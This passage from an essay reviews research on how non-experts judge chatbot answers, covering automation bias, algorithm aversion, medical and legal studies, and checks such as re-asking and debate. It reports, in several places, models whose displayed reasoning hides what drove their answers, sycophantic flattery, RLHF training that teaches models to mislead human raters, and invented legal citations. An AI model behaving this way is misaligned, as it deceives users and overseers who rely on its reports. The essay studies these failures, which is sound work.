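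Bell's main complaint is that new definitions leave the important questions unanswered. Even if everyone accepted Freiman's concept, nobody would know any better when to believe a chatbot. This is a little severe, since the label can matter to someone who thinks hearers may believe a stranger without positive reasons. That person has to decide whether hearers may believe machines on the same terms. It would be unwise to assume so, because one common defence of believing strangers is that people generally mean to tell the truth, and this doesn't apply to a program that means nothing.

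Bell recommends treating an AI system *as if* it were a human witness and seeing what follows. He borrows a test for good analogies from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. A conclusion about people carries over to machines only if the two have observable similarities, those similarities are what make the conclusion true of people, and no known difference would break the connection. The test supports judging programs by their track records, because a good record makes an expert worth believing by showing how often she is right, and programs can be right or wrong in the same way. It does not support resenting a program, because resenting a careless witness presupposes that she could have taken more care.

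### What a user can find out about a machine

The patient's problem with his two cardiologists has an equivalent for machines, which Hauswald calls the "subject/2-AI" problem. Someone who does not know a subject has to decide which of two AI systems to believe about it. Bell thinks Goldman's evidence should help here too, and that none of the differences he lists between people and machines prevents this.

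This is too optimistic. Bell's own list of differences includes training data and the further training developers do afterwards, and both affect how much weight a machine's agreement, fluency or past success deserves. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* surveys the strategies people use to assess familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge. Each of Goldman's five kinds of evidence is available for a chatbot in some form, but each can mislead in ways it seldom does with people.

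**Stated reasons.** Goldman hoped that a novice could learn something from seeing which expert could answer every objection. A chatbot can write an able defence of either cardiologist's opinion, so an ability to answer objections shows much less. Some models also display a "chain of thought", or step-by-step working, before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that this makes them seem intellectually superior and encourages people to defer to them. But the working can leave out what most influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint led the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to change its answer, its displayed working mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the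 time.

**Other models.** Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes, and chatbots that search the web can also pick up the same false page. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported that he had published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself at the top. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were both repeating it. Someone who checked one against the other would have been reassured by their agreement, even though both had relied on the same false page. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did not repeat the ranking as fact, so asking a third system would have helped in this case.

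Benchmarks and audits correspond to a doctor's examinations and licence. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and an audit is an outside examination of a system. A doctor takes her examinations in person, but the model that earned a score may not be the one people use. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on a popular leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The public version later placed 32nd.

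*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the leaderboard before the launch. Choosing the best of many scores makes a model look better than it is, even if nobody cheats. If all 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score 10 points up or down, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

**The developer's interests.** The patient could discount one cardiologist's advice because only she earned a fee from the operation. He will have trouble doing this with two chatbots, since both probably come from companies that want him to keep using them. He may also watch for the wrong sort of bias, such as hidden advertising, and overlook a chatbot's constant praise for his ideas. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. The company said it had given too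 much weight to short-term feedback from users.

A user who has checked a chatbot's answers has some evidence of his own about its accuracy, but usually less than he thinks. If he checks 20 answers and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, since a chatbot with that error rate would give 20 correct answers in a row about one time in twenty. The answers he could check were probably also the easier ones.

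Accuracy on one task can also be a poor guide to accuracy on another. In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which earned it a gold-medal score. Two months later, a test called ClockBench measured how well 11 models could read the time from pictures of clocks with hands. The best model, another version of Gemini, got 13% right, while people got 89%. Later models may well read clocks better, but the common inference that someone who can solve Olympiad problems can also tell the time fails here.

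Under Lange's rule, users should not defer to a system outside the domain in which people have validated it, and the clocks suggest how narrow that domain can be. If a chatbot has correctly explained every leaflet in the patient's medicine cabinet, he still has hardly any evidence that it can read a photograph of his heart tracing.

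## How often do people notice when an automated system is wrong?

In most experiments, people who cannot check an automated system's answer tend not to notice when it is wrong, and people with a good deal of training often miss the mistake too. If the heart patient sends the chatbot his photograph anyway, and it wrongly tells him that his heartbeat is harmless, he probably won't notice the mistake. The answer might strike him as odd, but he cannot check it against the tracing.

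Psychologists call this *automation bias*. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two types of error it covers. In a *commission error*, someone follows an automated system's wrong advice, as the patient would if he cancelled his next appointment because of the chatbot's answer. In an *omission error*, someone misses a problem because the system did not report it. If the chatbot attributed his palpitations to coffee and never mentioned his new tablets, he might stop wondering about the tablets. Omission errors seem harder to catch, because everything the patient reads may be true.

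### From cockpits to mammograms

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments stayed in view and were always right. People who had the computer missed events that it failed to report, and they sometimes followed its recommendations even though the instruments contradicted them. People without it were better at noticing events, presumably because they had to keep watching the instruments. Anyone could have found the computer's mistakes by looking at the right dial, so they were not esoteric in Goldman's sense.

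Later experiments have mostly measured commission errors, perhaps because researchers can stage a wrong answer more easily than a missing one. One exception is *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), which concerns programs that withhold a prediction when they are unsure. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives, in which people miss something that is there. They may have taken the lack of a prediction to mean that there was nothing to find.

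*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, the best-known medical experiment from before chatbots became common. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. They believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product. To build the radiologists' trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

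| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread most of these images when the suggestion was wrong. But they resisted bad suggestions far better than beginners did and did no worse with good ones, so experience had not simply made them more likely to reject any suggestion. The size of the drop in accuracy may be different in hospitals, because a real program might make other kinds of mistakes and make them less often. The table also doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have read the images without suggestions.

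### Doctors who get wrong advice from a chatbot

Unlike the simulated mammography program, which gave only a category, a chatbot also gives an argument, which could make a mistake easier to find or easier to believe. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to test how wrong advice from ChatGPT affects diagnosis. The errors were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

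*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations.

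Three doctors who did not know which version each participant had received then marked the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Doctors given the sound set of recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the sound set and 76.1% with the flawed set.

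These averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed recommendations chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time in the other three. So they probably overcame the error, or never read it, more often than not. The radiologists did worse, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A doctor who ignored a flawed recommendation would still have lacked the help the other group got. Other studies included an unaided comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

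Every doctor in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. Even after 20 hours of it, though, doctors were still sometimes misled. They could have caught some of the remaining errors. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors scored 7.6 points higher when a warning signal drew their attention to doubtful recommendations.

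### Members of the public with a chatbot

Most patients know much less medicine than these doctors. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report the largest of the recent experiments on medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios. One described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had led them to choose it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, often the National Health Service's.

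When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition, and also less likely to name one from the doctors' list of serious "red flags". They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

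Bean and colleagues found that some of the models' knowledge never came up because people left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. A relevant condition still came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but fewer than 34.5% of final answers included one. So about half or more of the people whose conversations mentioned a relevant condition must have left it out of their final answers.

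People who cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones leave out some right ones and accept some wrong ones. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 possible conditions in a conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been right 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added very little.

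Users had almost no chance of noticing some mistakes. Two participants described the haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Anyone who saw both replies would have known something was wrong, but each participant saw only one. A few users steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one appears to have deliberately held back a symptom to test whether the suggested conditions would fit it.

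Bean and colleagues collected these conversations between August and October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions, which would help with the missing details. People with real symptoms might also take more care than people with invented ones. Higher exam scores are a weaker reason to expect better results. The three models mostly passed licensing-exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario that fewer than 20% of its users got right.

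### Why wrong answers sound right

One participant in Bean and colleagues' study said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". People rely on impressions like this because chatbots don't usually show how likely their answers are to be right, even though developers can often get a fairly good estimate from the model. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches users in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

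The study used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. For each question, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its own answer. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. The 301 participants, all from the United States, judged 40 questions each. Most knew little about the subjects of the harder questions, so they had to judge mainly by the explanation.

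Steyvers and colleagues then paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the right one had received the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence gave about 75% for multiple-choice questions and 78% for short-answer trivia, but people's confidence gave only 59% to 60%. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions because the researchers had deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so people would probably have been less overconfident about an ordinary mix of questions.

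In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in answers that began with "I am sure" than in those that began with "I am not sure", which is sensible if the words reflect the model's confidence. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. The long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones any better than a nine-word statement did.

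Training can make a model's mistakes harder to notice. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to produce answers that get high ratings. If the raters cannot always spot mistakes, the model can also earn high ratings with wrong answers that seem right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested models before and after such training on questions about long texts and on programming tasks. After the training, people with only a few minutes to check were more likely to accept the models' wrong answers, although the models had not become better at the tasks and nobody had trained them to deceive.

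*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that the step-by-step working some models display makes a program seem like the kind of thing that could judge a question, because it reads like a person's thoughts. Users defer to the program only if they also think it judges better than they do, just as they wouldn't ask a random person to work out a dose of medicine. The common image of computers as precise and objective encourages them to think so.

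The paper presents this as an argument, not an experimental finding, but cites studies that fit it. In one, clinicians saw AI outputs with several explanations, and many didn't notice when two explanations stressed opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some said "the model must know something I don't". They let an authority's verdict replace their own reasons, which is called preemption, even though their own reasons were good. In another study, Xu and colleagues gave lay people and primary care doctors AI explanations of skin conditions. The lay people showed more automation bias, and the experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

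### Citations that seem to support a mistake

When a chatbot cites its sources, users can check those as well as its prose. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a chatbot for skin diseases that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to passages from them (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported it, and could change their own answer.

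Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse with CORA than without it. The more interesting results concern the questions on which either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| | A citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
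| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors hardly ever accepted a wrong answer from CORA unless a citation seemed to support it, in which case they gave up a correct answer about two times in three. Relying on the citations was reasonable, since CORA was right much more often when they seemed to support its answer. But they misled the doctors in the cases where a warning was most needed.

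The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the experiment did not vary the citations at random. Doctors who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been more likely to see support for it in the passage, in which case their belief partly caused the rating. The doctors also had to judge every source, which people seldom do in ordinary use. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* reports that under 1% of people who see a Google AI summary click through to check it against its source.

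### Errors that anyone could check

Many of the mistakes described so far were hard for the people involved to check, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, mainly used questions that most adults can check with a minute's thought. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

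In three experiments with 1,372 participants, some people answered questions alone and others could consult a chatbot, which they did on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. People with it got 71% right when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its correct advice over 90% of the time and its wrong advice about 80% of the time.

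Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing over a well-defined task, such as giving a sum to a calculator. In their experiments, using a chatbot made people more confident, even after it had misled them. Participants were more likely to surrender if they trusted AI more, scored lower on reasoning tests or enjoyed hard thinking less. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them after each question whether they were right improved their accuracy, but the chatbot's wrong answers still lowered it.

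Across all three experiments, participants accepted the faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. These figures make the harm look larger than it was, because people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, and many of those who accepted a wrong answer would have given one anyway. Accuracy fell from 46% among people working alone to 31% among those given faulty answers, so about a third of the people who would have been right without the chatbot were wrong with it.

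Shaw and Nave write, in a passage reproduced by Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*, that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. Even if the chatbot was right on only half of the questions, people with access to it averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for people without it. But people followed its wrong answers almost as readily as its right ones, which is harder to defend because they could have told the two apart with a little arithmetic.

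### Why rare errors escape

Researchers need to show people many wrong answers to measure anything in an hour-long session. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of their cases. A good system in ordinary use is wrong far less often, which makes its mistakes harder to catch, even for someone equally alert.

Suppose that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A user doubts 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. He catches 6 mistakes, misses 14 and raises 49 false alarms. His doubts are six times as common for wrong answers as for right ones, yet only 6 of his 55 doubts are justified. The same user would look much more perceptive with a worse chatbot:

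| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of doubts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 14 | 49 | 11% |
| 200 | 60 | 140 | 40 | 60% |
| 500 | 150 | 350 | 25 | 86% |

How he should respond to a doubt depends on which chatbot he is using. Suppose he replaces every doubted answer with his own, which is right 60% of the time. With the worst chatbot, he corrects 90 wrong answers and spoils 10 correct ones. With the best one, he corrects about 4 and spoils about 20, so he would do better never to overrule it. Checking each doubted answer would help in both cases, if he has some way to do it, but with the best chatbot he would have to make about nine checks for each mistake he found, and most people would give up long before that.

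The example assumes that the user stays equally alert throughout, but he probably wouldn't. At this error rate, there is a 55% chance that his first 30 answers contain no mistakes, and Dratsch and colleagues used only ten correct suggestions to establish their program's credibility. If he came to doubt only 10% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, he would have about 39 fewer false alarms and would catch 2 of the 20 mistakes.

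An error rate of 2% is realistic for some narrow systems. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a program's help. The program was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. The pathologists were surely better at spotting mistakes than the invented user, but trusting the program was also less risky for them, because with its help they changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one 477 times. Even if they had followed all 120 wrong predictions, the program would have corrected them far more often than it misled them. As a system improves, it becomes more sensible to stop looking for its mistakes, and people find fewer of them.

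### When people ignore good advice

People also reject advice they should take. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues popularized the term in 2015, when they found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

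Early trials of GPT-4 in medicine fit this pattern, with doctors making only partial use of a good system. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose statistically significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did very well on its own. In a later trial on managing patients' care, GPT-4 improved the doctors' scores, but they still did not clearly outperform the model alone.

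In Chanda and colleagues' data, the doctors were wrong and CORA was right 171 times, and the doctors kept their wrong answer in 61 of these cases. They were right and CORA was wrong 48 times, and they gave up their right answer in 17 of these. They therefore made more than three times as many errors by rejecting good advice as by following bad advice. If they had switched to CORA's answer in all 219 cases, they would have been right in 171 instead of 141. A wrong diagnosis is equally bad for the patient however the doctor reached it, though Chanda and colleagues regard giving up a right answer as the more dangerous error.

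Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study did not gain by rejecting the model's answers either. They chose a different answer on 18% of the multiple-choice questions and were right on 33% of those, while the model was right on 39%.

The same people can make both mistakes. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors who assessed one reasoning model trusted 67 of its incorrect outputs and distrusted 37 of its correct ones. People who cannot tell good advice from bad can be expected to show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, so the two need not reflect opposite personalities. Someone who rejected four in ten answers at random would reject 40% of a system's wrong answers and 40% of its correct ones. If a warning to be more sceptical made them reject six in ten at random, they would reject 60% of each, without getting any better at telling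 right answers from wrong ones.

People seem to defer more to a system when its answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and when the answer is long or comes with a citation that seems to fit. They defer less when they are sure of their own opinion, which may be why experts are especially prone to algorithm aversion. These factors have little to do with whether the answer is right. Training in the subject is the main thing in these studies that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, as the very experienced radiologists showed. A doctor can therefore be better than her patient at rejecting wrong advice but also more likely to reject advice that would have corrected her.

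Experiments may also exaggerate automation bias, because participants know that nobody will be hurt. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared notes by doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes by doctors who did not. The two sets differed little on a statistical test, so the doctors evidently did not copy PreA's assessments wholesale. But they may have independently agreed with PreA or paid it little attention, and the similarity of the notes does not show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

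A user should worry more about automation bias if the system is usually wrong when they disagree, and more about algorithm aversion if it is usually right. The heart patient has no training in reading tracings, so a good system will often be right when he disagrees with it. A program that has misread 2% of thousands of tracings like his deserves more confidence than his hunch. He has little reason to trust a chatbot that is right half the time about photographs of tracings, even if it tells him in the same assured tone that his heart is fine.

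## What helps a non-expert catch an error they cannot check directly?

A heart patient who cannot check a chatbot's reading of his tracing can still look up the guideline it mentions, ask it the same question the next day, or have a second chatbot argue the opposite case. He can judge the results of these checks more easily than the tracing, but some are better evidence than others of whether the reading is right.

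### Looking up the parts that anyone can check

Most answers that a novice cannot judge as a whole contain some claims he can check, which Goldman calls exoteric. A litigant may not be able to tell whether a chatbot's legal argument is sound, but he can find out whether the court decisions it cites exist. If one does not exist, he has good reason to doubt the rest of the argument.

People often skip this check. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the database *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), he had identified 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and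 the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

The true number must be higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many of the inventions go unnoticed, that courts don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most American rulings come from state trial courts, where researchers cannot easily find them. The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits the fall mostly to better models and tools, and he told Robert that he does not think there are many cases, all things considered. The latest figures may still rise as more decisions are found.

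Most cases in which someone files a citation without looking it up involve people representing themselves, as Nadia Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. They may not know where to look, although her organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for checking citations. Lawyers have less excuse, but the Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes one in Louisiana whose law clerk found invented quotations in a draft written by the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented.

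That lawyer believed the output was accurate. Others were short of time. Charlotin adds that legal citations all follow the same format, so a model can easily imitate one, and that no lawyer knows every past case, so an unfamiliar name doesn't make them suspicious. Checking also seldom seems worth the effort. If one citation in 200 were fake, a lawyer who looked up all 20 in each brief would find nothing wrong in about nine briefs out of ten.

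Someone who tries to check an answer may end up relying on another automated system. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. According to the passage quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

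The other limitation is that a real decision may not support the argument it is cited for. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists seven misrepresented decisions as well as ten invented ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Someone has to read and understand a decision to notice that it does not support the argument, and a novice may be unable to do that. Nadia Hicks also warns of arguments that hurt the client in ways that are hard to notice, and these may cite nothing false.

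When a non-expert looks up the cases an answer cites, a failed check is much better evidence than a passed one, because a single invented case shows that nobody looked it up. Finding twenty real cases shows only that the cases exist. A passed check will become even weaker evidence as developers reduce the number of invented citations.

Open-ended research can make people more confident in an answer even when it is wrong. This happened in the second of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), where people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. A narrow question, such as whether a quotation appears in a given judgment, leaves less room for this because the answer is yes or no. A new American court rule quoted by UNC Law Library similarly requires filers to verify that the authorities they rely on "exist and are accurately cited".

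### Asking the same system again

The lawyers in both cases checked the answer by asking the same chatbot that had made the mistake. Asking again can expose the mistake if the chatbot was guessing, because it may guess differently the next time.

Suppose that a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. The user asks all 100 again in new conversations, and 4 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones change:

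| | Right the first time | Wrong the first time | Share of first answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 85 | 6 | 7% |
| Different answer the second time | 5 | 4 | 44% |

A changed answer is a useful warning, since nearly half of the first answers that later changed were wrong. An answer that stays the same is only slightly more likely to be right than before, and 6 of the 91 stable answers are still wrong. Asking a third time might expose another one or two errors, but those that remain after each round are harder to expose by asking again. A model that learned a false claim from its training text can repeat it indefinitely. Asking a different model helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

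How the user asks can also affect the answer. A model trained to please users may change a correct answer when someone asks whether it is sure. Asking again in a new conversation, with neutral wording, avoids some of this.

Recchia and colleagues' first experiment comes closest to testing repeated questioning. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They first gave their own answer, then questioned a version of GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. They could restart the conversation and were given advice on how to cross-examine the model. They knew that it was right most of the time but not always. Each person's four questions included exactly three that a model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

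Participants therefore had to resist a wrong answer on 192 questions, and they ended up with the right one on 72. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants, who did not know the subject, caught the model contradicting itself or put the answer together from several replies.

Overall, though, questioning the model did not help. The participants answered 71% of the questions correctly, whereas they would have got 75% right by accepting the model's direct answers. By that comparison, they gained 72 correct answers by questioning the model and lost about 100. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022 by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. On its factual questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the result does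 not support the idea that persistent questioning helps people find the right answer.

### Explanations and admissions of doubt

Explanations ought to help people who know enough to check them, because a bad reason may be easier to spot than a bad conclusion. Longer explanations did not help the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study, who mostly knew too little to check them.

An explanation can help a non-expert catch an error when the explanation takes less work to check than the problem takes to solve. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. A simulated AI told participants which exit a maze led to, and was sometimes wrong. Finding the way out of a hard maze takes a long time, but anyone can follow a highlighted route and see whether it runs through a wall. Participants accepted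 fewer wrong answers when they were given explanations like this. The explanations helped less when the maze was easy enough to solve without them, or when they were hard to follow.

Mazes are unusual because the explanation of an answer contains everything needed to check it. A chatbot might tell the heart patient that his tracing shows "isolated ectopic beats with normal conduction". He would have to learn to read tracings to check that, so the explanation would only make the answer more persuasive. If the chatbot said that the beats are harmless because he takes no medication, when in fact he does, he could see the mistake at once. A patient could therefore ask the chatbot to list the facts about him that its answer depends on.

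Admissions of doubt can help a user choose which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and says it is unsure about 20. If 6 of the wrong answers are among those 20, a user who checks only the doubtful answers will find 6 mistakes, and 5% of the remaining 80 answers will be wrong. If only 2 of the wrong answers are among them, the user could expect to find just as many by checking 20 answers at random.

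Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of expressions of doubt on 404 people in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. Participants answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When it expressed doubt in the first person, they agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. They still accepted some wrong answers, however. The benefit also depends on the system expressing doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues showed that models often contain usable information about how likely an answer is to be correct, but a developer has to make sure that the wording reflects it, and a user cannot tell from one conversation whether it does.

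### Answering before the machine does

A user who writes down an answer before seeing the chatbot's will at least notice when the two answers differ. The user also has to think about the question, which many of Shaw and Nave's participants seem not to have done.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think before accepting advice. People had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask to see it. In an experiment with 199 participants, people accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy hard thinking. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that wants customers to like its chatbot has little reason to adopt them.

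A disagreement is also only as informative as the user's own opinion. Suppose that a chatbot gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, and that its mistakes are independent of the user's:

| How often the user is right alone | How often they disagree | Chance that the chatbot is wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 55% | 46% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% | 31% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |

Someone who is only guessing will disagree with the chatbot half the time, whether it is right or wrong, so they learn nothing from the disagreement. Recchia and colleagues' participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the chatbot. At that accuracy, a disagreement hardly raises the chance that the chatbot is wrong above the usual 10%. For a doctor who is right 80% of the time, a disagreement triples that chance.

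Answering first therefore suits people who already have some expertise. Even so, the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study, who all answered first, kept wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. A disagreement is best treated as a reason to look up the answer or ask someone, because the chatbot is still at least as likely as the user to be right in every row of the table.

### Debate between two systems

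In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers to a question, either taking turns or writing at the same time and then replying to each other. A judge who knows less than either system decides which answer is right. Developers could also train the systems by rewarding whichever wins.

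The proposal depends on the conjecture that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The side with the false answer has to defend every step of its argument, while its opponent can attack the weakest one. Suppose one system tells the heart patient that his heartbeat is harmless and cites a large trial. Its opponent replies that the trial excluded people who take his tablets, and quotes the relevant sentence. The patient then only has to decide whether that sentence means what the opponent claims, rather than weigh all of cardiology.

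The conjecture could be false. A dishonest debater might exploit the judge's prejudices, or build an argument so long that the opponent knows there is a flaw but cannot find it.

Debate resembles Goldman's indirect justification, in which a novice infers from how two experts argue which of them knows more, and then trusts that one. But if both debaters are copies of the same model, neither knows more than the other, so the judge has to infer directly from the arguments which answer is true. The debaters' equal fluency removes one of the worst distractions in a dispute between people, but the judge still has to assume that true answers are easier to defend. If they are not easier to defend in front of that judge, the debate does not help him identify the true answer.

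#### Experiments with a hidden text

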